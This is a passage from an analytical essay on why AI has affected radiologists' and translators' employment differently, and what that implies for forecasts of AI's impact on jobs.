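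In radiology, though, cheaper reading lowers the total cost of a scan only a little, because a scan also requires a machine and a technologist. If reading were a quarter of the cost, an 18% saving in radiologists' labour would lower the price by less than 5%, and elasticity would have to exceed 4 to keep employment steady. Medicare also sets its own fees. According to the ACR Bulletin, the American College of Radiology's magazine, payment to radiologists per patient fell by 29.1% after inflation between 2005 and 2021, although they delivered 13% more services. That cut came from Medicare's fee formula. The doctors who order scans don't pay the fee, so they are more likely to respond to how long a report takes.

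### How much of the day goes to reading

The 36.4% figure comes from *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013), the Vancouver study of 14 radiologists that Langlotz averaged with a smaller one. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports that the radiologists spent another 12.7% of their time on protocols, 7.1% on personal time, and the remaining 43.8% on other activities, including teaching, meetings, procedures and talking to other doctors.

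Works in Progress used the figure to argue that radiologists spend a minority of their time on diagnosis. One reader objected that meals shouldn't count as part of the job and that many radiologists neither teach nor do procedures. The reader also thought the figure included interventional radiologists, but the researchers had left them out. Diagnostic radiologists do some procedures too, which take up 10.9% of their time according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. Excluding personal time raises reading to 39% of the day, and excluding procedures as well raises it to 44%. Excluding teaching would raise it further.

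Other estimates are mostly higher. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology business intelligence for service planning and workforce modelling* (2020) says a typical British diagnostic radiologist may spend only 40% of planned time on reporting. AuntMinnie describes a study in which pediatric radiologists spent 52% of their time interpreting scans and nearly all the rest on interruptions. Observers watched the radiologists only in reading rooms, so the study would have missed meetings and procedures elsewhere. Langlotz uses 67% for reading and procedures together, and also tests 80% because his sources lean towards teaching hospitals.

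| Estimate of time spent reading | Share | *L* if reading speed doubles | Growth in volume needed to keep employment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanoa and colleagues, whole day | 36% | 0.82 | 22% |
| Royal College of Radiologists | 40% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Dhanoa and colleagues, without personal time and procedures | 44% | 0.78 | 29% |
| AuntMinnie, pediatric radiologists | 52% | 0.74 | 35% |
| Langlotz, including procedures | 67% | 0.67 | 50% |
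| Langlotz, higher figure | 80% | 0.60 | 67% |

If reading scans took 67% of radiologists' time, a 25% rise in volume would leave employment 17% lower instead of 2% higher. At 80%, radiologists would need almost as much growth in volume as translators to keep employment from falling. The small share of time spent reading is therefore a weak explanation for why radiologists have fared well, particularly those in private practice or teleradiology who read scans most of the day.

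The model also assumes that AI doesn't change the other tasks. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software automates one or two tasks, "you just expand the time you spend on the other tasks". But Reiner, Siegel and colleagues (1999) found that one of those other tasks shrank after a Veterans Affairs hospital in Baltimore replaced film with digital images in the 1990s. Doctors consulted radiologists in person 82% less often about ordinary X-rays and 44% less often about CT and similar scans, mainly because they could look at the images themselves. Langlotz assumes that within five years AI will cut the time radiologists spend on protocols by 60% and the time they spend talking to technologists and referring doctors by 30% or more.

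### How much faster reading gets

Most tests have found much less than a doubling of reading speed. In ordinary clinical work, chest specialists who could see an AI program's results read chest CT scans in 22.1% less time, according to Imaging Technology News (2022). That makes *k* about 1.3. If AI sped up all reading by that much, *L* would be 0.92 with the Vancouver share of time and 0.85 with Langlotz's.

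False alerts can even push *k* below 1, as Langlotz points out in Hardner's *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Hardner also quotes Jeff Chang, co-founder of the reporting-software company Rad AI, as saying that saving radiologists an hour a day could raise productivity "by up to 25% or more". Saving an hour of an eight-hour day would raise it by only 14%. Chang's figure would be right for a five-hour day, or if it refers only to the time spent on reports.

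On Langlotz's assumptions, radiologists could read X-rays or mammograms twice as fast as now only if AI handled many of them without a doctor. He multiplies the effects of several kinds of software. The largest effects come from drafting reports, which cuts reading time by 20%, and from letting AI handle some scans alone, which he assumes it could do for 40% of X-rays, 50% of mammograms and only 3% of other scans. Multiplying his central estimates gives a saving in radiologists' reading time of about 55% for X-rays and 26% for CT. If a doctor still had to read every X-ray, the saving there would also be only about 26%.

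### Where the 25% rise in caseload came from

Quiroz-Gutierrez credits the 25% figure to the Journal of the American College of Radiology. It probably comes from the same study in that journal as the figures on scans per radiologist, but that study, by Matthew Davenport and colleagues, estimated the growth in exams at about 31%. In Radiology Business's account of the study, 25% appears only as the share of radiologists in the busiest group, so someone may have confused the two numbers.

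If exams grow by 31% and reading speed doubles, the model predicts about 7% more radiologists, but the practices in the study had nearly 24% more. The number of radiologists per exam therefore fell by about 5% (1.24/1.31 ≈ 0.95), much less than the 18% the model assumes, and AI may not have caused any of that decline.

The example in which reading speed doubles is therefore a poor description of the past few years. Radiologists kept their jobs mainly because the number of scans grew and AI saved them little time. There is no evidence from this period that employment would hold up if AI halved reading time.

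### What happened when hospitals dropped film

An earlier technology, digital imaging, did save radiologists a lot of time. Once it replaced film, they no longer had to wait for someone to find and hang the films. Works in Progress cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital, where radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the change, nearly halving the labour per CT scan.

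Savings elsewhere were smaller. Reiner, Siegel and Hooper timed four radiologists and found that reading CT on a screen took 16.2% less time than reading it on film. At St George's Hospital in London, reporting times fell by 27% to 36% after the hospital introduced digital images and digital dictation, but each radiologist reported only 18% more films, according to Health Imaging's *PACS powers productivity improvements*. If those times measure the radiologist's own work rather than the patient's wait, the results fit the model with reading taking up roughly 42% to 57% of the day and the rest of the job limiting the gain.

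Hospitals laid off no radiologists. Instead, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Works in Progress attributes much of this growth to shorter waits. After digitisation, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from an emergency department, and from 84 hours to 35 for patients admitted to hospital. Doctors also found new uses for faster scans. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common for trauma patients.

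Even if shorter waits caused all of the growth, these figures imply a demand elasticity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with respect to the wait. An elasticity below 1 means fewer jobs only when the price falls in proportion to the labour required. The wait fell by half or more, while labour per X-ray fell by about a fifth if Vancouver was typical. Reports can arrive much sooner without much less work because most of the wait is time when nobody is reading the scan. With 1.6 times the volume and 0.79 times the labour per X-ray, there would be enough work for 26% more radiologists.

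Comparing the Baltimore hospital with a similar one in Philadelphia that still used film gives a rough estimate of how much of the growth digitisation caused. Between 1993 and 1996, as the Baltimore hospital went filmless, its exams per inpatient day rose by 82%, compared with 38% in Philadelphia. Exams per outpatient visit rose by 21% in Baltimore and 1% in Philadelphia. Relative to Philadelphia's, Baltimore's imaging rate therefore rose by about 32% for inpatients and 20% for outpatients. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that digital images increased demand substantially, though by less than the national rise of 60%.

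AuntMinnie's *New study confirms stabilization of imaging use* reports that the number of imaging exams per 1,000 Medicare patients peaked at 4,422 in 2008 and fell to 3,410 by 2016, below the 2003 level. Part of this fall may reflect changes in how Medicare grouped exams for billing. Among privately insured adults aged 45 to 64, use also fell after 2008, but by only 9%.

A study that AuntMinnie describes found that neuroimaging exams per 1,000 emergency visits rose from 175 in 2016 to 316 in 2025. Reports took longer to arrive over much of that period, and AuntMinnie notes that most of the increase came after 2022. Hinton's explanation, that doctors ordered more scans because reading got cheaper and faster, fits the move away from film much better than it fits the AI era. An ageing population partly explains today's growth, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists.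 Reality is far more complicated* (2026) adds that other doctors order scans out of legal caution.

The long waits do mean AI could increase demand for scans in future. If it cleared the backlog, doctors might order scans they now avoid because the report would come too late. Radiologists would then keep more of their work than a model that assumes a fixed number of scans predicts.

### When the customer doesn't need the professional

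In the model, every job still goes through a radiologist or a translator. This is nearly true of American radiology, where patients and their doctors can't simply buy a machine's reading instead. But when a translation client uses a machine translation as it stands, the translator loses the whole order, including the research and correspondence that AI did nothing to speed up.

Losing even a modest share of orders makes employment much harder to sustain. Suppose a fifth of clients follow the companies that have dropped the human check and stop using translators altogether. With *L* at 0.55, the remaining clients would have to order 127% more translation to keep employment steady, compared with 82% if no clients left. That would require a demand elasticity of about 1.4 instead of 1.

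This is also why the volume of translation is a poor guide to translators' jobs. People now translate far more text, but most of the additional text goes through free or cheap software. In the model, *V* counts only the work that clients still pay people to do. On the freelance platforms, rates for post-editing fell and translators also received fewer orders, so cheaper human translation evidently didn't attract enough new business to replace the work lost to machines.

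Radiologists would face the same problem if hospitals could use AI without them, but several rules and business arrangements prevent this. Better AI would remove only some of these barriers.

### Payment and insurance

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for poorer people, pay for a radiology exam only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. This requirement applies however accurate the software is, so officials or lawmakers would have to change it, though a strong record of accuracy would make the change easier to defend.

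The requirement that a doctor make the final reading protects radiologists' jobs less than it might seem to, because a payment rule doesn't by itself determine how long the reading takes. If AI drafts were nearly always right, a radiologist might approve several times as many scans a day and still meet the requirement.

The threat of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason to read scans more carefully. More than 38% of them have faced a malpractice suit, according to Issue Number One, and Works in Progress reports that diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts. Malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has "reviewed and authenticated". One insurer, Berkley, has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

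Insurers worry about software partly because its mistakes can happen together. Suppose 500 radiologists each miss two cancers a year that they should have caught. An insurer can expect about 1,000 claims, spread over the year and among many hospitals. A program with the same average error rate might cause few claims for years, then miss hundreds of cancers in a month after a faulty update. Insurers would be more willing to cover a more accurate program, but a single fault could still affect every hospital using it. They would also want a record of claims, which they can't get until hospitals use the software.

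A manufacturer can take on some of this risk. Digital Diagnostics, which sells the eye-screening program IDx-DR, compensates clinics for damages caused by the program's mistakes if they used it exactly as its label requires. Covering one test on eye photographs is easier than covering every possible finding on a CT scan, but the example shows that companies can get around the insurance problem without a new law.

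### Licensing and the supply of radiologists

*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* makes the legal argument most bluntly. It argues that radiologists have reasonable job security because the law prevents their customers from hiring anyone else, a competitor who replaced them would still have to pay them, and anyone who replaced them would probably be sued. Better AI could help a program meet the regulator's standard for autonomous reading, but it wouldn't give the program a medical licence, and hospitals would still have to solve the payment and insurance problems.

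Unlike radiologists, translators have no licensing protection, except for the few documents that need an expert's signature. The lack of licensing hurts them more as AI improves, because clients become willing to do without translators for more kinds of text.

Rules also restrict how many radiologists the country can train. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* explains that a 1997 law capped the number of residency positions funded by public insurance at 1996 levels, so hospitals that want more have to find other money. Hospitals have funded some extra positions this way, but training takes years and 32% of practising radiologists are over 55. Hospitals therefore have little reason to cut jobs when AI saves time, though better AI could ease the shortage.

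### Who pays for a mistake

The value of having someone check a machine's work depends on how often the check catches a mistake and how much the mistake would cost. Suppose a translator charges $60 to check a document, and one document in 100 contains a serious error that she would catch. The check is worth the money if such an error costs the client more than $6,000 on average. If the software improves until only one document in 1,000 contains such an error, the average error would have to cost more than $60,000 to justify the same fee.

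Better AI can remove the reason for checking subtitles or product descriptions long before it removes the reason for checking scans, because a missed cancer can kill a patient and lead to a very large legal claim. Translation clients may also ignore some of the harm that errors cause. If a company publishes a confusing manual, its foreign customers suffer most of the inconvenience, and the company may never learn that the translation was to blame.

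Patients have a similar reason to worry about autonomous reading. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that removing the radiologist shifts the risk to patients, since nobody has settled who is accountable for an AI's errors. Better AI would make those errors rarer, but courts, lawmakers or contracts would still have to determine who pays for the rest.

### Freelance contracts

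Translators' contracts also help explain why they felt AI's effects so quickly. The Financial Times notes that freelancers lack the regulations and long-term contracts that protect employees. An agency that pays by the word or the minute can offer a lower rate on the next order, and a freelancer must accept it or lose the work. To make the same saving, a hospital would have to renegotiate salaries or dismiss people, and radiologists are so scarce that they could easily go elsewhere.

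The pay cuts also show who benefits when AI saves time. If an agency cuts its rate in proportion to the time saved, the translator earns the same per hour, and if it cuts the rate further, as with subtitles, she earns less. A radiologist whose practice pays per scan earns more per hour by reading faster, until Medicare or the practice lowers the fee.

Better AI will probably give agencies a reason to cut freelancers' rates again, as long as enough translators accept the new terms, and it won't make freelancers' contracts more secure. Only the law, collective bargaining or a shortage of good translators is likely to change that. Translators with scarce expertise already have more bargaining power, particularly when they deal with clients directly.

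### Whether radiology's barriers are legal or technical

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that if his organisation was ready to take on the regulatory challenge, it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI right away. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, responded that the remark reflected "zero understanding of radiology". Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes both men.

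On the technical side, AuntMinnie's article on risk says that AI doesn't yet perform consistently across hospitals or show good judgment in ambiguous cases. If that is right, repealing the payment rule would change little, because hospitals would still need a doctor to catch the mistakes. Works in Progress takes a middle position, emphasising poor performance outside the test setting but also saying that better models alone won't remove many of the obstacles.

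American hospitals can already legally use AI that helps a doctor read scans, but most of these programs aren't saving much time. This supports the technical explanation, because they should be saving a lot of time by now if the law were the main barrier. The law could still be part of the reason, since a doctor who is legally responsible for every report may check it more thoroughly than the software's accuracy justifies.

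Whether the main barrier to AI in radiology is legal or technical probably depends on the type of scan. Under Langlotz's assumptions, requiring a doctor to read every X-ray would more than halve the time AI could save on X-rays. The same requirement would make almost no difference for CT, because he expects AI to handle only 3% of those scans alone. The legal barrier is therefore already important for normal X-rays and screening mammograms, and the technical barrier for most complex scans. Langlotz made his 3% guess before Alibaba's abdominal CT model matched senior radiologists in a reader test. If similar models perform as well in ordinary hospitals, the law will become the main barrier for more of a radiologist's work.

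## Drawing conclusions about AI timelines

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will be able to do a given kind of work. An impact timeline is a forecast of when that ability will change employment, pay or output, so it also depends on the lag between the ability and its effects. Two forecasters could agree that AI will be able to do most desk work by 2029, but one who assumes a lag of three years would expect the effect on jobs in 2032, and one who assumes a lag of 20 years would expect it in 2049.

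In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman describes four steps from a new technique to its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies build it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations and lawmakers change their procedures and rules to suit the products. In radiology, CheXNet was an invention and the programs sold to hospitals are products. The last step would include changing the German guideline that has two radiologists read each screening mammogram.

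Someone who forecasts capabilities well may be poor at forecasting impacts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes far more capable than people, published predictions in 2021 about the following five years. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor are his opponents in this debate, but his concession makes their account more credible.

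### The argument from radiologists

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, uses radiology and the spread of cash machines to argue that people should expect "neither utopia nor ruin from AI deployment". Others draw a stronger conclusion about timing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI has matched radiologists for years.
2. If AI disrupted skilled work soon after matching the people who do it, radiologists' jobs would have fallen by now.
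3. Radiologists' jobs have not fallen.
4. Disruption of skilled work is therefore far off.

AI has matched radiologists for years, but only on particular findings. In a post quoted in Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2*, Narayanan wrote that, as far as he could tell, no one had identified a task at which radiologists beat AI. The September 2025 test on difficult cases contradicts this, since radiologists did far better than the best general-purpose model. The first strong evidence that one program could match radiologists across most of a difficult type of scan came in September 2026, with Alibaba's abdominal CT model. Hospitals have had nine years to replace radiologists since CheXNet, but only three months since the Alibaba model.

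Test results can also be a poor guide to clinical work. Works in Progress describes a study of 27 doctors that found almost no correlation between their accuracy on a standard set of mammograms and their accuracy with real patients. A weak correlation isn't surprising among so few doctors of broadly similar skill. Still, if a test doesn't predict which doctors do better in the clinic, software that beats doctors on the test may not beat them there. Andrew Moriarity, the Michigan radiologist who has to check his programs' output, told Issue Number One that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary cars. He thinks medical AI today is closer to self-driving cars in 2010 than in 2026.

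The second premise, that quick disruption would already have cost radiologists their jobs, assumes that hospitals were free to replace them. Ben West disputes this in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*. He checked a sample of ten AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use themselves. Only one had its own billing code, and providers could bill for it only when it was combined with human labour. One reader replied that patients were never likely to buy these products, and that the real threat was hospitals sending scans to an AI company. The reader also suggested that the law may forbid replacement partly because the software isn't good enough. West accepted that the products are probably not more clearly safe and effective than spectacles, but he called that a very high bar. American businesses can't supply even spectacles until a licensed optometrist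 has examined the customer. Better AI could therefore weaken the legal barrier, though it might have to be exceptionally safe.

West also points out that the number of radiologists is a poor test because their supply is limited. In a shortage, a fall in demand would first reduce vacancies and slow pay growth. But pay has kept rising, so his point strengthens the third premise. The number of radiologist jobs in America has not fallen, although nobody knows how many there would have been without AI.

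Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion "far off" wouldn't follow. They show only that disruption did not come quickly in one occupation. How much longer it will take depends on why it hasn't happened yet. Newman suggests four reasons: only a few hospitals really use AI, radiologists do important things that nobody has tested, rules and resistance prevent replacement, and extra scans take up the time saved. He suspects that all four matter, in that order of importance.

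In the British census, most radiology departments use AI but have noticed little change in workload, so the main problem seems to be how little work the programs save rather than how few hospitals have them. A better model could change that within a year or two, whereas an obstacle such as a payment rule could last for decades.

### Radiology as a model for the first years

In her Works in Progress essay, Deena Mousa draws a more limited conclusion from the same history. She calls radiology "a useful model for the first years" of AI that does well on tests of an occupation's tasks, because the programs do less well in hospitals, regulators and insurers resist them, and radiologists do a lot of work besides reading scans. She expects software to create more human work at first in jobs with varied tasks, high stakes and elastic demand, but allows that "sharp increases in AI capabilities could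 certainly alter this dynamic".

Her conditions help explain why translators have done worse, since their tasks are less varied and the stakes are low for many texts. She gives content moderation as another exception, since machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. But those percentages probably overstate how many jobs machines replaced, because people could never have reviewed most of the posts.

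Mousa concludes that "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become". The machines did improve and radiologists did become busier, but the first probably wasn't the main cause of the second. An ageing population and cautious doctors would have produced many of the extra scans anyway. Her essay is more persuasive about why AI had little effect at first than about AI increasing the demand for radiologists.

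### The argument for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change for a much wider range of jobs. In September 2025 they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". On their view, a dramatic or disappointing new model is little reason to revise forecasts of how fast employment will change.

One of their reasons is that people can have access to AI without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Organisations and laws change even more slowly. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the cost of not replacing it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories,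 which required new ways of organising production. He expects the main effects of AI to unfold "over decades".

The same presentation uses radiology as a case study. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and in his post on radiology he says the hardest parts may lie at the boundaries between tasks. For example, a radiologist may notice that a scan doesn't answer the doctor's question and arrange a different scan. This is plausible but hard to test, since someone could credit any job's survival to work at the boundaries. Translators did such work too, and clients who accepted raw machine output did without it.

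Narayanan and Kapoor developed their view further in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2026). They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering a result for which someone is accountable. They argue that AI has mostly compressed execution, and that better AI won't be enough to remove the other two. They think this pattern applies to most knowledge work, and say that overlooking it led to overconfident predictions about radiologists.

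Their best evidence comes from 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and store code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in the lines of code these developers wrote but only a 30% increase in software releases. Both could be true if writing code takes 26% of the time needed for a release. Making it eight times as fast would then cut the total time to 77% of what it was (0.74 + 0.26/8), so developers could make 30% more releases. Studies have put the share of time spent coding at 9% to 61%, so 26% is plausible. Even instant coding would raise releases by only about 35%, but if AI also halved the time everything else took, developers could make 2.7 times as many releases as before.

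The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI will speed up deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor say limited capability isn't why those layers resist automation. Yet one of their reasons for keeping people in charge is that today's AI is too unreliable to release important software without careful checks, and reliability is a capability. They also argue that society can choose, through law and shared norms, to keep people accountable even if AI becomes reliable. That is a better reason to expect a long lag, but it depends on people making that choice, and translation clients often haven't.

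A month later, Narayanan gave a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul and illustrated the argument with two hamburgers. According to Fortune (2026), the meat represents execution and shrinks to a sliver with AI, while the buns represent decision and delivery and grow. This goes further than the June essay, which described those two layers as largely unchanged. In radiology, any such growth would mean radiologists spend more time advising doctors or planning scans. The time studies are too old to show whether that has happened.

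In a footnote to the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. In the main text, they argue that even self-improving AI would face outside obstacles that it could not remove by redesigning itself.

### Why some people expect faster change

A Carnegie Endowment paper by Tawil sorts the debate into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "patient", including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect gradual change over several decades or longer. The "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it removes. The healthy market for radiologists is compatible with all three views, because even the alarmed are mostly making predictions about the next ten years.

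West replies directly to people who use radiology as evidence against predictions of rapid change, in response to a New York Times article by Lohr. The article noted that AI companies' leaders expect AI to surpass people at most cognitive work within a few years, then presented radiologists as a "telling case study." West thinks few jobs have as much legal protection as radiology, so its history is a poor reason to dismiss research on falling wages elsewhere. He also describes Hinton's prediction as an offhand remark and thinks its failure shows little about more careful forecasts. That description is too generous, since Hinton seems to have made the remark often and attached a deadline to it.

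Anyone who expects general AI agents soon can also reply that the software hospitals have had is narrow. According to Works in Progress, covering even a modest part of a radiologist's day would mean switching among dozens of programs and putting the right question to each. If a chest X-ray could show 20 important findings and a hospital has reliable programs for 19, the radiologist must still look at the whole image for the twentieth, so the programs save little time. A system that reliably covered all 20, checked the patient's history and answered the treating doctor's questions could save nearly all of the radiologist's time.

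In a study published by Anthropic, economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026) cite a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which AI may affect employment only after it has reached every task in a job. If so, the effect on jobs could be small for years and then arrive suddenly. Responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may come gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

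The difference between single-purpose tools and general agents is a good reason not to extrapolate far into the future from the radiology record, but it doesn't explain the contrast with translation. Google's neural translation system was also a single-purpose tool, and it reduced freelance sales because many clients wanted only the translation it produced. A general agent that could do everything a radiologist does would still need permission to report scans, and someone would still have to be liable for its mistakes. How quickly AI disrupts a job therefore depends on whether it can deliver everything the customer needs and whether the customer is free to accept it.

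Many economists' forecasts also depend on how capable they expect AI to become. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* describes a survey of economists about the next five and 25 years. Most expected slightly faster growth, without a sharp break from the past. They envisaged far more drastic change if AI improved rapidly, which they thought unlikely but plausible. So they expect AI's impact to take a long time partly because they expect moderate technical progress. Anyone who thinks rapid progress is likely could accept their economics and still expect disruption much sooner.

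### How much the radiologist figures should change a forecast

Under Bayes' rule, how far a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how likely the evidence was if the belief is true compared with if it is false. The probabilities here are only illustrations.

Take a belief about capability, that general AI will arrive early. Suppose someone puts this at 50%. Steady radiologist employment up to 2026 was likely in either case, because AI that arrives in, say, 2029 can't have replaced anyone yet. If it was 90% likely with early general AI and 95% likely with late, the new probability of early arrival is

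0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.49

The belief barely moves, from 50% to 49%. Radiologists' employment is almost useless as evidence about when general AI will arrive.

Steady employment could be much more informative about the speed of adoption. Suppose a reader again starts out 50% confident, this time that employers replace skilled workers quickly once AI can do their tasks. If steady employment was 20% likely under fast adoption and 90% likely under slow adoption, observing it should lower the reader's confidence in fast adoption to 18%.

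One person could not consistently use both sets of numbers, because they imply different overall chances of steady employment (92.5% in the capability example and 55% in the adoption example). Most of the disagreement is about the 20% figure, which would be reasonable if AI had been able to do most of a radiologist's work for years and hospitals had been free to use it that way. Higher figures lead to much smaller changes in belief.

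| Chance of steady employment under fast adoption | Chance under slow adoption | Belief in fast adoption, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 90% | 36% |
| 70% | 90% | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

A figure around 70% seems fairer than the last row, which fits the view that single-purpose tools are no evidence of how employers will treat general agents. Radiologists are in short supply and have unusual legal protection, and the software covers little of their work, so their jobs would probably have survived even if employers elsewhere adopted AI quickly. But hospitals were also slow to use legal programs that assist radiologists, which is some evidence of slow adoption in general.

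Evidence from translation, by contrast, favors fast adoption. If a marked loss of freelance translation work was 90% likely under fast adoption and 60% likely under slow adoption, seeing that loss would raise a 44% estimate of the probability of fast adoption to 54%. An estimate that had already fallen to 18% would rise only to 25%. This calculation assumes that the two occupations provide independent evidence once the speed of adoption is known, which is only roughly true.

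Early disruption of most skilled work would need both early general AI and fast adoption. If each has a 50% chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%. The radiology evidence lowers this to 9% if the first row of the table is right, or to 22% if the third row is. The large drop therefore comes entirely from assuming that radiology was a fair test of adoption.

### The argument from translators

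People who expect early disruption can cite translators to argue the opposite. AI became good at translation before most other desk work, and freelance translators then lost orders and pay. By this reasoning, people in other desk jobs should also lose orders and pay as AI gets good at their work.

The losses on freelance platforms are well established, and the estimate of 28,000 missing American jobs, though uncertain, suggests the effect wasn't limited to freelancers. Extending these findings to other desk jobs is harder to justify. The Financial Times asks whether translators are a special case, since it is hard to think of a job closer to what a large language model does. The network design behind today's language models was first developed for translation, so it isn't surprising that translators felt the effects early.

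The Financial Times argues that AI has taken over the routine part of software developers' work, typing out code, and left experienced developers more time to solve problems and coordinate with others. In translation, by contrast, AI has taken over the creative part, deciding how to express a meaning in another language, and left people to check the result. On this view, the effect on workers depends on which part of a job AI does rather than how much of it. But the newspaper notes that beginners in software did more of the routine coding, so the same change could help senior developers and hurt junior ones.

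Software employment figures also show that growth can hide a loss. AI as Normal Technology reports Federal Reserve economists' finding that the number of software engineers is still rising, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave roughly 9% fewer jobs than otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor find the overall picture reassuring, and point out that some of the missing employees may have started their own businesses. But Frey found the same pattern among translators before 2023, when their number was rising more slowly than it otherwise would have.

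Among jobs done at a computer, the most likely to follow translation are those in which the customer receives a finished file, is allowed to use a machine's version, loses little if it contains a mistake, and buys the work one order at a time. Much routine copywriting fits this description. A finance director's job does not, because other people depend on the director's decisions and hold the director responsible for them. Many desk jobs lie somewhere between the two.

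Translators' employment also responded to AI more slowly than people often assume. Google's translation app appeared in 2010, yet the combined number of American interpreters and translators kept growing for most of the following decade. The Financial Times reports that their share of American employment has fallen almost 20% below its peak, with the marked fall coming only in the last five years. If other desk jobs follow the same pattern, prices and freelance orders should fall well before headcount does.

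### Evidence from other occupations

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same firms up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment had grown about 6% at these firms overall and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

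Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The change came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Base pay showed little sign of adjusting.

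Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap among young workers but do not estimate how much of it AI caused. The gap narrows when they control for the education an occupation requires, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. Brookings describes research that found job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which fits rising interest rates better than AI. But the gap among young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so interest rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

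Unemployment has changed much less. Massenkoff and McCrory measured exposure to AI using both estimates of what language models could do and records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for at work. They found no clear difference in unemployment since late 2022 between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% whose tasks hardly appeared in those records. However, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14%, which was barely statistically significant. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, also finds no sign of extra unemployment among exposed workers. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed.

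These results don't rule out severe losses in a small occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Interpreters and translators hold about one in 2,300 American jobs, or at most about one in 575 of those in the most exposed quarter. If all of them became unemployed at once, that group's unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.2 points, too little to detect. Translators could therefore be losing work despite reassuring national figures, and their losses wouldn't prove those figures wrong.

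Call centres are a larger test. Fortune (2026) asked economists in May why employment in cheap offshore call centres had kept growing. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia suggested that AI makes it easier to trade labour across language barriers. The article cites eBay as a precedent, where machine translation of listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Translation software can therefore create work for sellers abroad while reducing it for translators.

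Others argue, according to Fortune, that AI's weaknesses will keep the call-centre industry going. Call centres resemble translation more than radiology in that a company can let software answer its calls without a licensed professional. If call-centre employment has grown anyway, the freedom to replace people isn't enough to cause disruption while the software still handles the work badly.

### Whether the lag is getting shorter

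The cases differ in both the age of the technology and the kind of job, so they are weak evidence that AI now affects jobs much faster than it used to. Nine years after CheXNet, radiologists' employment shows no clear effect. Freelance translators lost work within a year of ChatGPT's release, and young employees in exposed occupations began to fall behind within about two years. But freelancers would probably have felt the effects first in any period.

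A fairer test would follow one occupation through successive technologies. Freelance translation sales also fell after Google switched to neural translation in 2016 and 2017, so the quick response to ChatGPT wasn't new. The available studies don't measure the delay before each drop precisely enough to show whether it shrank. In radiology, the delay can't be measured because it hasn't ended.

We have good reasons to expect AI adoption to take somewhat less time than adoption of earlier technologies. Companies can now give a new model to hundreds of millions of people as soon as it is ready, whereas internet users in the 1990s had to wait for cheaper computers and faster connections. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in AI as Normal Technology that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. A general model can also move into a new occupation without anyone first building a separate program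 for each task.

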